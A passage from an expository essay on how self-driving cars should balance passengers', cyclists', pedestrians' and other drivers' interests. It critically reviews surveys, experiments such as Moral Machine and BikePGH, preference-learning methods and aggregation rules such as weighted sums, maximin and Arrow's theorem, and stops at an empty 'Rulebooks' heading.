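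People also react badly when something meant to protect them harms them. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. The second vaccine goes wrong about half as often. Similarly, a passenger might turn down a car that prevents many crashes because it occasionally causes one.

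### Is the higher demand a bias or a fair claim?

The case for calling it a bias is that waiting for safer cars leads to more deaths. Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more American lives over 30 years. The estimate depends on the cars improving as they drive more and on people being willing to use them. People may also underestimate how dangerous the roads already are. In the British survey, the average guess at how many people were killed or seriously injured in 2023 was 11,402, while the official figure was 29,711. A 10% reduction would mean almost 3,000 fewer people killed or seriously injured each year.

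Nobody can measure the safety of a new car precisely. If the estimate could be off by 30 percentage points in either direction, a car that seems 10% safer than average might be 20% more dangerous, while one that seems 50% safer would still be safer than average in the worst case. It is sensible to want a margin when the evidence is thin. A careful driver also has good reason to want the car that replaces her to drive better than average.

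The American researchers asked whether people would ride in the car, and people can fairly refuse a ride for any reason. Keeping the car off the road needs a better justification because it also affects people who want to ride, including some who cannot drive, and people whom human drivers will injure in the meantime. Limited evidence is a good reason to wait, but it becomes a weaker one as the cars drive more miles. Distrust that no amount of evidence would change does not justify keeping them off the road.

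A cyclist has a stronger claim than a reluctant passenger because she will meet the car whether or not she trusts it. But if the car is kept off the road, a human driver may pass her instead. She can reasonably insist that the car be safer than that driver for cyclists in particular, not only for road users on average.

### Passengers want a car that drives as they think they drive

Two cars can be equally safe and still drive differently. One might keep its distance and take corners slowly while the other drives fast and close to the car in front. A company could avoid choosing between these styles by having each car copy how its occupant drives.

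Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people would like a car that drives as they do. They had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. At a later session, the students rode as passengers through parts of the course in four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the steering so the students wouldn't recognise their own driving.

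Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. But on each task, 80% to 93% of them chose the style they thought was most like theirs, and about half were wrong about which one that was. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

If a company copies how its customers drive, many of them may find the car too aggressive. Asking them how they drive may not solve this, because they may describe their driving inaccurately. Letting them try several styles seems better, although the preferred style changed with the situation, so one setting might not suit a whole trip. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, the students on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own.

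The experiment had only 15 students, and the statistical test counted each student's choices on four tasks separately, as if about 60 people had taken part. The simulator also couldn't reproduce the feeling of braking or cornering. None of the tasks involved a pedestrian or a cyclist, so students who preferred a defensive car showed only that they liked keeping away from other cars.

### The same person in two cars

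Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, asked the same people to judge a car as its passenger and as another driver on the road. They compared an ordinary automated car with one that copies nearby drivers when those drivers all behave alike. In simplified form, the software of the copying car subtracts a penalty from the score of each possible trajectory:

$$\text{penalty} = \beta\,\frac{d(\mu,\psi)}{\sigma^2}$$

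Here $\psi$ is what the car plans to do, $\mu$ is what the other cars do on average, $d$ is the distance between $\psi$ and $\mu$, $\sigma^2$ is how much the other cars' behavior varies, and $\beta$ is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose the traffic averages 65 mph where the limit is 55. If the other cars' speeds have a standard deviation of 1 mph, the penalty for staying at 55 is 25 times as large as it would be with a standard deviation of 5 mph.

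Participants watched videos in which the copying car moved over for an ambulance, sped up with the traffic, and followed other cars off the motorway at the wrong exit. In the first study it also swerved around a stalled car that the ordinary car hit. When the researchers left that scene out of a second study, 83% of participants still preferred to ride in the copying car, and 91% preferred to share the road with it.

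The statistics imply that there were only 12 participants, so the gap between 83% and 91% is one person. One participant wanted to ride in the ordinary car and share the road with the copying one. But the close agreement between passengers and other drivers is weak evidence of what people outside cars want, because both roles put the participant in a car, where keeping up with speeding traffic is convenient. Someone cycling along the same road might prefer the car that keeps to the limit.

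### A slow cart behind a pedestrian

Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) did include the pedestrian's view in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* They surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about an automated golf cart that carries passengers through an airport or a shopping mall at up to 9.5 mph. About half imagined riding in the cart, and the rest imagined walking near it. In one sketch, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian, much like the car behind the cyclist, with other people on one side and a row of pylons on the other.

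Passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian until it had room to pass. Many called this the safest option, and some said the cart should not rely on people getting out of its way. But most of those who imagined being the pedestrian said they would move aside.

Each group seems to give way to the other, but not simply out of politeness. Several pedestrians disliked having the cart behind them or were afraid that it would hit them. A company that watched people step aside might mistake their nervousness for willingness to let its carts through. The two groups also answered different questions, since the pedestrians chose what they would do and the passengers chose what they expected the cart or the pedestrians to do.

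When the cart met a single pedestrian coming the other way, passengers thought passing on the right was much safer than waiting for the pedestrian to clear the path. The pedestrian group had no clear preference. When a crowd blocked the way, though, passengers thought asking people to let the cart through was more dangerous and less appropriate than following them. Both groups preferred that the cart stop completely rather than steer around a child.

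The survey respondents were looking at drawings and did not actually have to wait behind a pedestrian. A passenger about to miss a flight might feel differently. The researchers also did not ask about a cart with a human driver, so some of these preferences may have nothing to do with automation.

### What cyclists in Pittsburgh noticed

Uber began testing automated cars in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with employees at the wheel to take over if necessary. BikePGH, a local group that campaigns for cyclists and pedestrians, then asked people what it was like to share the road with the cars. Its *AV Survey Results 2017* (2017) covers 1,119 people, and its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) covers 795, nearly half of whom said they were members of the group.

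To BikePGH's surprise, respondents in both years felt slightly safer around automated cars than around human drivers. In 2019, 72% thought the technology would make the streets safer and 15% thought it would make them more dangerous. Many respondents in the earlier survey praised the cars for keeping to the speed limit, using turn signals and not getting angry, which was partly a complaint about Pittsburgh's drivers.

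Some cyclists reported cars passing closer than the four feet that Pennsylvania law requires, and some pedestrians reported cars that did not stop for them at crosswalks. Human drivers tended to move towards the middle of the road when a cyclist was in the bike lane beside them. The automated cars kept to their lane but often stayed close to the line, which left cyclists less room than they were used to.

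People outside the cars also wanted to know what the cars would do next, which a passenger can usually ignore. "How do i know if AI sees me?" one respondent asked. Another, who had spent years learning to read aggressive drivers, found the cautious cars hard to predict. Caution can annoy people inside the cars as well. One respondent was riding in a self-driving car that would not make a "Pittsburgh left", a local custom in which a driver lets an oncoming car turn left first. The oncoming driver waved the car through and refused to move until it went, so the employee at the wheel took over.

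Designers might never think to ask about places like Railroad Street, where two sets of tracks cross the road at a sharp angle and cyclists have to swerve to cross the rails head-on and avoid falling. One cyclist said that most human drivers anticipate the swerve and hang back. Several cyclists in the 2019 survey complained that automated cars did not give them enough room.

The surveys are much better at finding problems like this than at measuring opinion. In 2017, BikePGH emailed 2,900 members and only 321 (11%) replied. The other 798 respondents found the survey on BikePGH's website, on social media or in the news. People with frightening stories may have been more likely to answer, but so may people excited about the technology, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased. In 2019, 94% of respondents had a car in the household and fewer than 5% were under 24, so the surveys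 include few of the people who depend most on walking and cycling.

### What experience changes

Between the two surveys, the share of respondents who had met an automated car while cycling rose from 35% to 53%. Feelings about automated cars improved slightly, complaints about close passes became rare, and many people described their encounters as unremarkable. The cars may have got better, people may have got used to them, or those who disliked the cars most may not have answered the second survey.

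BikePGH concluded in 2017 that experience with automated cars makes people more accepting of them. Among the general public, 20% of those who had never ridden near an automated car disapproved of testing in Pittsburgh, compared with 16% of those who had. If the 798 respondents from the general public were split evenly between the two groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Among BikePGH's own members, about 10% disapproved whether or not they had ridden near one.

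Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, also links familiarity with acceptance. Among people with a car, those who knew the technology extremely well rated the safety of automated vehicles at 4.0 out of 5, while those who did not know it at all rated it at 2.8. This evidence is probably not new. Bedekar attributes the data to a city survey of more than 1,200 people in 2021, but the main table covers 787 people whose familiarity with the technology almost exactly matches BikePGH's results from 2019. People who already like the technology may also read more about it, so familiarity could be a result of acceptance rather than its cause.

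News can change opinions too. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, 37% of the Pittsburgh respondents said they felt more negative about sharing the road with automated cars, and about 60% said their view had not changed. Many blamed Uber more than the technology. In national polls that Shariff and colleagues cite, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018.

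More recent disputes have been about how driverless taxis behave every day. In October 2025, American regulators opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses and asked the company to stop operating when children were getting on and off. Waymo refused, but recalled its software that December.

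The parents would have a fair complaint even though human drivers pass stopped school buses too and Waymo could reply that its cars have fewer crashes overall. When a human driver does this, the police can deal with that driver, but a software fault can put children at risk wherever one of the fleet's cars meets a school bus. The rule is also easy to state, and a company can test its cars against it before they drive near children. These are better reasons to ask more of a machine than a general feeling that machines should be perfect.

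Waymo also made its cars more assertive in 2025, arguing that timid cars disrupt traffic. Passengers and the drivers behind them save time, but people on foot may have come to rely on the old behaviour. Some cyclists in Pittsburgh admitted that they often "test" how automated cars respond to them, and a cyclist who has learned that the car always waits is in danger if it stops waiting. Human drivers' habits change slowly enough for other people to notice, but a company can change how its whole fleet drives in one software update, so it ought to tell other road users when it does.

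## What surveys and driving records show about people's values

A company that wants its cars to take account of passengers, pedestrians and cyclists has to find out what they value, either by asking them or by studying how people drive. The company would learn something different from each method about, for example, a car following a cyclist.

| Method | What it could show | What it leaves open |
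|---|---|---|
| Crash dilemmas | Whose life people would protect if the car had to hit someone | How much delay or fear is acceptable when nobody is hit |
| Comparing trajectories | Which of two ways of passing people like better | Why they like it better |
| Expert interviews | What counts for and against crossing the line | How many other people would agree |
| Driving records | How often drivers pass, and how closely | Whether the drivers or the cyclist think it right |

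### A car that people approve of but would rather not buy

The best-known surveys are about crashes in which somebody has to die. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys they ran between June and November 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

Of 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise deaths), their median choice for the most moral programming was 85. The number of lives saved mattered, since only 23% of people in the next survey approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

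They were less keen to own such a car. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this separately for how moral each one was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and how likely they were to buy it. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for comfort with others having it, and 33 for likelihood of buying it.

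The researchers call this a social dilemma. If every car minimised deaths, each of these crashes would kill one person instead of ten. But someone who buys a car that protects its passengers avoids being that one person, and the ten who die instead are probably strangers.

Governments often deal with such problems by making everyone comply, for example by requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. Participants disliked that solution for self-driving cars. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 out of 100 if the government didn't regulate the cars and 21 if it required them to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and his co-authors therefore worry that such a rule could lead to more deaths overall, by delaying cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

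These figures are weak evidence of what people would buy. Participants were paid 25 cents to move a slider and didn't have to choose a car, and the researchers warned that they had measured public feeling when the issue was very new. People also now encounter driverless cars mostly as taxis rather than as cars to buy, and a taxi passenger doesn't choose how the car is programmed for a crash and may never find out. The conflict of interest remains, but it now falls mainly on the company, whose customers are the passengers.

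### The role a person imagines

The same surveys show that people's moral judgements depend on the situation they imagine themselves in. In one, 259 participants imagined being in a car during a crash, either alone or with someone else. They rated sacrificing the people in the car as less moral when they pictured a family member beside them than when they pictured themselves alone. Even with a family member, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66). But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for one that would protect them.

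In the exercise with 100 points, the median score was the same whether people judged what was moral or thought about other people's cars. It changed only when they thought about buying a car themselves. A company that asked people what its cars should do would therefore get different instructions than if it asked them what car they would like.

Both answers are sincere, but the first is a normative expectation and the second is a preference, and they suit different decisions. How softly the seat reclines affects only the occupant, so the company can go by what occupants prefer. How closely the car passes a cyclist puts someone else at risk, so the answer to the moral question is a better guide, because asking people what they prefer encourages them to answer as the person who gains.

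These surveys mostly varied who was in the car. Bonnefon and colleagues report no version in which participants imagined being one of the pedestrians. The results therefore show that people favour themselves and their families as passengers, but not how much they would favour themselves as pedestrians.

### Forty million decisions

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected far more answers through an online game in ten languages. In a typical scene, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If the car stays on course it kills one group of characters, and if it swerves it kills another. The player clicks on the outcome he or she prefers, and a session has 13 such crashes. The game varies nine things:

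- whether the characters are humans or pets
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- how many there are
- their sex
- their age
- their fitness
- their social status
- whether pedestrians are crossing legally
- whether the car has to swerve to save them

More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more often players spared characters with a given feature than characters without it, averaging over the other factors. Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points, which means that players choosing between a young group and an old one spared the young about three times in four.

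The largest survey on the subject found a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Of its nine factors, this is the one closest to the conflict between an occupant and the people outside the car.

The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their scores were on the nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the third is largely Latin American. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125, so some countries' scores are much less certain than others'.

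The more serious problem is that players selected themselves. Suppose 60% of a country's people would spare the passenger, while the other 40% would spare the pedestrian and are three times as likely to play the game. Only 60 of every 180 players, or one-third, would then spare the passenger. Recruiting more players in the same way would make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true 60%.

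The paper reports that about 490,000 players also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and that none of these traits reversed the direction of any preference. If the sample has too many young men, for example, correcting for that should change the strength of the preferences but probably not their direction. But this check covers only about a fifth of the players, and nobody who didn't play.

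The game also makes everyone choose whom to save. Suppose 80% of players think social status should not matter and choose at random, while 20% always save the person of higher status. The higher-status person then survives in 60% of the scenes. This average looks like a public preference for high status, although 80% of players have none.

### Should preferences be screened before they guide policy?

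Players favoured characters of higher status, such as executives over homeless people, though less strongly than they favoured the young. Hardly anyone would want a car programmed to do the same. Some ethicists have argued that public preferences should influence the design of automated vehicles only after being screened for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. The preference for executives would fail that test, while the preference for saving more lives would pass, at least under theories that give weight to the number of lives saved.

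Awad and colleagues had already accepted part of this objection in their paper, where they say that policymakers need not follow public opinion. They give the example of a German ethics commission, which proposed in 2017 that cars should put human life above animal life and not distinguish between people by age. Players agreed with the first rule and strongly disagreed with the second. The researchers say that a government that refuses to give children special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car kills children, but they don't conclude that Germany should change the second rule. They add that agreement among ethicists is of little use if the public rejects the result and won't use the cars.

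This reply is sensible, but it treats public opinion mainly as something for governments to anticipate and doesn't cover when opinion should change a rule.

Screening has its own difficulty because the major theories disagree about some of the cases in question, including whether a car may kill one person to save several, so whoever chooses the theories has a large say in the answer. Screening works best on preferences that most people would disown if someone pointed them out, like the tendency of drivers in Portland to stop less often for Black pedestrians. It helps much less with the cyclist, because no major ethical theory determines how many seconds a passenger should wait. People's opinions may be some of the best evidence available on questions like that.

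### Comparing ways of driving through the same scene

Crash dilemmas can't supply that evidence either, because nobody in them is late or frightened. Researchers can learn about ordinary driving by showing people different ways of driving through the same scene and asking which is better.

For a 2021 dataset called the Reasonable Crowd, Helou and colleagues had annotators compare trajectories that a car could take in 92 traffic scenes. Each scene has several trajectories. Annotators compared them two at a time, and the dataset gives the number who preferred each.

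In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons to test a ranked set of driving rules, of a kind a planner could use to settle conflicts. Rules about collisions and other immediate dangers came first, followed in order by rules about staying on the road and on the correct side of it, keeping a good distance from others, being easy for others to understand, and taking precautions against what might happen next. For each pair of trajectories, the researchers checked whether the rules favoured the one most annotators had chosen.

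| Who or what chooses | Agreement with the group |
|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50% |
| Rules in one fixed order | 80.9% |
| The same rules, with distances and other settings adjusted to the data | 81.8% |
| A statistical model trained on the annotators' choices | 82.3% |
| The median annotator | about 84% |
| Rules reordered for each scene | 85 to 86% |

The fixed order did well given that nobody had trained it on these annotators, coming within about three points of a typical person. The researchers attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences among people, and say a perfect match is therefore unlikely.

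That is plausible, but 84% is how often one person sides with the majority, and software could in principle match the majority on every pair because the majority's choice in each is fixed. It also matters which pairs the rules get wrong. If they were wrong about 19% of pairs, a company might not worry about errors scattered at random, but it should worry if most of them involved pedestrians.

The test also left out two groups of rules, on progress and on passengers' comfort, because of limits in the dataset. Chang and his co-authors argue that the omission doesn't matter because those rules rank last. But a company therefore can't use the 81% figure to judge how much of a passenger's time people would give up for a cyclist's comfort.

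Agreement about choices doesn't show agreement about reasons either. When the researchers changed how they sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right, the trajectory selected by the rules changed in only 23 pairs, but the deciding rule changed 251 times. In another test, they required only a car's centre, instead of its whole body, to be on the correct side of the road, and agreement with the annotators fell by two points. A car that moves a third of its width over the double line to pass a cyclist breaks the rule only under the whole-body definition.

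### Why different scenes need different priorities

The rules matched people best when the researchers reordered them for each scene, always keeping immediate dangers at the top. For example, in one scene several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The fixed order favours swerving or changing lanes, because it ranks distance from others above making the car's intentions clear, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course.

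Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotators didn't blame the car for being too close because the pedestrians had approached it. The annotators may also have thought that a sudden swerve was more dangerous to people nearby. The comparisons can't separate these explanations. A company would need to separate them, because blame is a poor reason to give less room to a small child who wanders up to a car.

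Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers chose the order of rules for each scene. The four remaining groups of rules can be arranged in 24 ways, and the researchers picked the order using the same annotators' choices they then used to score it. The score therefore could not fall and might rise by luck. A fairer test would choose the order from half of the comparisons in a scene and score it on the other half. Until someone does that, the extra five points are probably an overestimate of how much people's priorities depend on the situation.

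### What people believe about the car

People who compare two clips of driving may also be judging what the car would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this problem. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains software on people's choices between pairs of behaviours. Researchers usually assume that the chance of someone choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

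$$P = \frac{e^{v_1}}{e^{v_1} + e^{v_2}}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are how good the person thinks each one is. The software works backwards from the choices to the values.

The paper gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road away from it. Suppose the time saved on the short road is worth 2 points and going over the edge is worth −100. Someone who believes the chance of going over is 1% values the short road at 1 point and chooses it 73% of the time. Someone who believes the chance is 4% values it at −2 and chooses it 12% of the time. They care equally about time and safety, but software that ignored their beliefs would estimate different values for them.

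To see whether real people behave like this, the researchers made clips in a driving simulator. Some participants first watched a car obey the law, avoid obstacles and overtake safely. Others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In one clip of each pair, the car drove faster but left less room for error, and in the other it drove more cautiously.

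People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who had seen the crashes would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who had seen good driving about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 138 of the original 259 participants and used only answers in which people said they were extremely confident, so the result may not hold for people who are less certain.

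Even a small effect matters to a company that collects preferences. If people ask for caution because they think the car is clumsy, their answers will go out of date as it improves. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of the car's current driving before asking what they prefer. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a company shows only flattering clips and gets the bolder preferences it wanted.

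Giving annotators accurate information doesn't solve the cyclist's problem, though. An annotator who knows that the car can hold its line to within a few centimetres may be happy with a narrow gap, but the cyclist beside the car doesn't know that and may still be frightened.

### Eighteen experts and one cyclist

To learn people's reasons as well as their choices, Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories, including safety, obeying rules, fairness, efficiency, comfort, the environment and local customs. Two of the categories concern a human driver who shares control, so they don't apply to a car that does all the driving.

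The experts then watched a video of the cyclist scene. Suryana and colleagues describe a passenger who has an important meeting and will arrive on time only if the car keeps its speed. The researchers asked the experts what would happen next, and some also said what ought to happen. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Several expected the person inside to take control and pass the cyclist. A designer can learn about impatient drivers from that prediction, but not how a driverless taxi should behave.

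Only the expert who specialised in law said the car should stay behind the cyclist. The paper cites six who thought it should overtake, even if it had to cross the double line. They mentioned the flow of traffic, emissions and frustrated drivers, and three of them thought a car following for a long time would make the cyclist uncomfortable. Safety could support either choice, since one expert thought overtaking was risky and another thought holding up traffic was.

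Finally, the researchers asked the experts to rank three people's aims. One refused, on the grounds that law and safety should decide the matter.

| Whose aim | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist, who wants a safe gap | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| The road policymaker, who drew the line for public safety | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| The passenger, who wants to arrive on time | 0 | 7 | 10 |

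The question set the cyclist's safety against the passenger's punctuality, so the experts' apparently strong support for cyclists reflects how they ranked those claims more than how they ranked the people. They might well have reversed the order if the cyclist had been in a hurry and the passenger in danger. The ranking doesn't settle what the car should do, since the car can give the cyclist a safe gap either by waiting or by crossing the line. It also doesn't show how long a passenger should wait when the gap is only a little tight.

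### Whom can experts speak for?

All 13 categories had come up by the fourteenth of the 18 interviews, which suggests that the researchers had heard most of what experts like these would say. But the experts were a narrow group. The researchers invited people in seven countries and report that the participants came from seven, but their list of participants shows only four: seven experts from the Netherlands, six from the United States, four from Britain and one from Israel. The researchers found them through their own contacts and through referrals, and they describe the findings as reflecting Western views.

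Experts can speak with authority about what sensors can detect, what the law requires and which considerations a designer is likely to forget, but they are less reliable on how other people feel. The claim that cyclists dislike having a car behind them is plausible, and some of the experts may cycle, but the obvious way to check is to ask cyclists. All nine professional drivers whom Dubljević and his co-authors interviewed disagreed with what experts had said about their jobs. The Delft interviews are therefore better used to suggest questions for a public survey than to replace one.

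### Learning from how people drive

A company could learn from recordings of drivers instead of asking people questions. The simplest method is imitation, in which software learns to do what the recorded drivers did in similar situations. This method needs no theory of what the drivers value, but, as Himmelreich pointed out, it also copies their faults.

These recordings show cyclists only as people whom drivers treat well or badly. They leave out cyclists who stopped using a road because it frightened them. So when a recording shows drivers passing close to a few bold cyclists who don't seem to mind, other cyclists may have been too frightened to keep riding there.

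Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates what drivers value from their recorded choices. It assumes that people more often choose what they value more, and looks for the values that make those choices most likely. According to *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019), models built on such values are easier to interpret than models that only fit the data, and they need less data. Researchers have used the method to model courteous driving.

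Suppose that 80% of drivers on one road squeeze past a cyclist and 20% wait for two minutes. Count each minute as a loss of 1, and let *k* be the loss that a driver attaches to passing closely. The equation for comparing clips then gives

$$\frac{e^{-k}}{e^{-k} + e^{-2}} = 0.8$$

so *k* is about 0.61, or 37 seconds. The software would infer that these drivers treat a close pass as being about as bad as a 37-second delay.

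Now suppose that half of the drivers who squeezed past never noticed how close they were. Among the remaining drivers, two in three passed knowingly, and *k* rises to 1.31, or 78 seconds. The estimate from the same recording doubles because of an assumption about what drivers noticed, which a camera on the road can't check. Neither estimate measures how the pass affected the cyclist.

Drivers' errors are often systematic. According to the 2019 paper, people interacting with each other depart in regular ways from what a rational calculation would recommend, and a car that ignores this may mispredict them and crash. The paper uses cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people give small chances the wrong weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. A car needs such a model to predict what human drivers will do, but that isn't a reason to build the same biases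 into the car's own decisions.

The timing of drivers' decisions also makes it hard to infer their values from driving records. A driver who pulls out into a small gap may care a lot about time, or may just have made up her mind too late. Some models treat a driver at a junction as gathering uncertain evidence until she has enough to act on. These models can account for dangerously late decisions, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that they are hard to fit to recordings of ordinary driving.

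A single manoeuvre can be ambiguous. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that drove itself into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and they interpret this as putting passengers' comfort ahead of staying on the correct side of the road. It could also be read as caution, since a puddle may hide a deep hole.

### What people do, expect and approve of

Recordings show what people do, which can differ from what they expect and what they think is right. The students who experienced different driving styles in a simulator generally preferred a more defensive style than their own. In the first crash survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its passenger, but only 67% thought cars would be programmed to minimise deaths. One British expert in the Delft interviews expected the car to stay behind the cyclist but thought it should overtake.

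People don't always drive the way they think they should. A driver who passes a cyclist too closely may be in a hurry, may have misjudged the distance, or may be giving in to pressure from the driver behind, and she might agree afterwards that she should have waited. A car that copied her would do the same routinely, even though impatience and pressure from other drivers don't affect it. Survey answers can mislead too, because it is easy to tell a researcher that one would always wait patiently behind a cyclist.

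A company could check surveys and driving records against each other. It could film a few hundred drivers passing cyclists, then ask both the drivers and the cyclists whether each pass left enough room. If drivers usually leave one metre but both groups think it should be one and a half, the company has a good reason not to copy the drivers. If the drivers are satisfied but the cyclists are not, more footage won't resolve the disagreement, and the company will have to decide how much weight to give each group.

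## How conflicting claims are combined into one way of driving

Even if a company has measured how passengers, cyclists and other drivers feel about each way of dealing with a slow cyclist, it still needs an aggregation rule to combine their claims into one trajectory. Different rules can make the car behave differently.

The scene now includes an oncoming driver, far enough away that the car could probably pass in time. The table gives each option an invented score out of 10 for how well it serves each person. The cyclist slightly prefers a wide pass to having a car behind her, and the oncoming driver minds only when the car is in her own lane.

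| Option | Occupant | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| Cross the line to pass | 8 | 8 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| Squeeze past | 10 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 3 |

The company could add up the scores, after multiplying each by a weight for how much that person's claim counts. The car then picks the option *a* with the highest total

$$W(a) = \sum_i w_i\, s_i(a)$$

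where $s_i(a)$ is the score of option *a* for person *i* and $w_i$ is that person's weight. With equal weights the car squeezes past, because the 10s for the occupant and the oncoming driver make up for the cyclist's 3.

A maximin rule protects whoever is worst off. It finds the lowest score under each option and picks the option where that score is highest:

$$\max_a \min_i s_i(a)$$

The car then stays behind the cyclist. The delayed occupant scores 4, while either way of passing leaves somebody with a 3.

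Under a strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, the designers rank the people. Option *a* beats option *b* if

$$s_1(a) > s_1(b), \quad \text{or} \quad s_1(a) = s_1(b) \ \text{and} \ s_2(a) > s_2(b)$$

and so on down the list. If the cyclist comes first, the car crosses the line, since that gives her an 8.

All three rules have well-known weaknesses. Adding up scores lets small gains for many people outweigh a serious loss for one. Maximin would delay a queue of 50 drivers to raise one person's score slightly, as long as none of the 50 ends up worse off than that person. A strict order can be just as lopsided, as when crossing instead of waiting raises the cyclist's score by one point and lowers the oncoming driver's by seven.

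Without the oncoming driver, the totals become 11 for staying behind, 16 for crossing and 13 for squeezing past. Crossing is then the best option under equal weights, maximin and the cyclist-first order. A company that forgot about the oncoming driver would find that every rule agreed, and might conclude that crossing was obviously right. Deciding who has standing, the first of Seth Baum's three decisions, can therefore matter more than deciding which rule combines the claims.

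The car's choice also depends on the weights. If the oncoming driver is included again, and her weight and the occupant's are kept at 1, the car still squeezes past the cyclist as long as the cyclist's weight is no more than 1.5. It stays behind when that weight is between 1.5 and 3, and crosses the line when it is above 3. Some extra weight protects the cyclist from a close pass, but a lot of extra weight endangers the oncoming driver to satisfy the cyclist's slight preference.

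### What does a score of 4 mean?

These calculations assume that one person's score means the same as another's. Suppose the occupant had given the options 8, 9 and 10 instead of 4, 8 and 10. The order is the same, but with equal weights, staying behind now scores highest, with 25 points to 23 for squeezing past. The company can't tell from the scores whether this occupant minds the delay less or just tends to give higher scores.

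Maximin has a different problem, because its choice can change when all of one person's scores fall by the same amount. If the occupant were gloomier and each of his original scores were 2 points lower, all the totals would fall equally, so equal weights would still choose squeezing past. But the lowest score for staying behind would be 2, and maximin would no longer choose it. Adding scores requires a point to be worth the same to everyone, while maximin requires the company to know whether an occupant at 4 is better off than a cyclist at 3. A strict priority order avoids both comparisons because it uses only each person's own ranking.

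In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, Dubljević, List and colleagues (2021) asked 19 experts, most of them co-authors of the paper, to rate the importance of 21 harms and benefits of introducing automated vehicles. The experts could use any scale they liked, so one expert's ratings could total at most 21 points and another's 2,100. The researchers then rescaled each expert's points to add up to 100. This stops people who use big numbers from dominating, but it also gives an expert who cared deeply about the harms the same influence as one who hardly cared.

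The same fix would be worse in traffic. If the company stretched everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10, it would treat the occupant's worst outcome, a two-minute delay, as equal to the oncoming driver's worst outcome, a car in her lane.

Instead of using scores, the company could let people vote on each pair of options. The occupant ranks squeezing past first, then crossing, then waiting. The cyclist ranks crossing first, then waiting, then squeezing past. The oncoming driver might rank waiting first, squeezing past second because the car could drift over the line, and crossing last. Two of the three would then prefer squeezing past to crossing, two would prefer crossing to waiting, and two would prefer waiting to squeezing past, so whatever the car does, a majority would prefer another option.

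This is an example of a general problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow identified. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) discusses it. With three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always produce a consistent order and also meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. And no single person should always get her way, a condition that putting the cyclist first gives up.

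### Rulebooks

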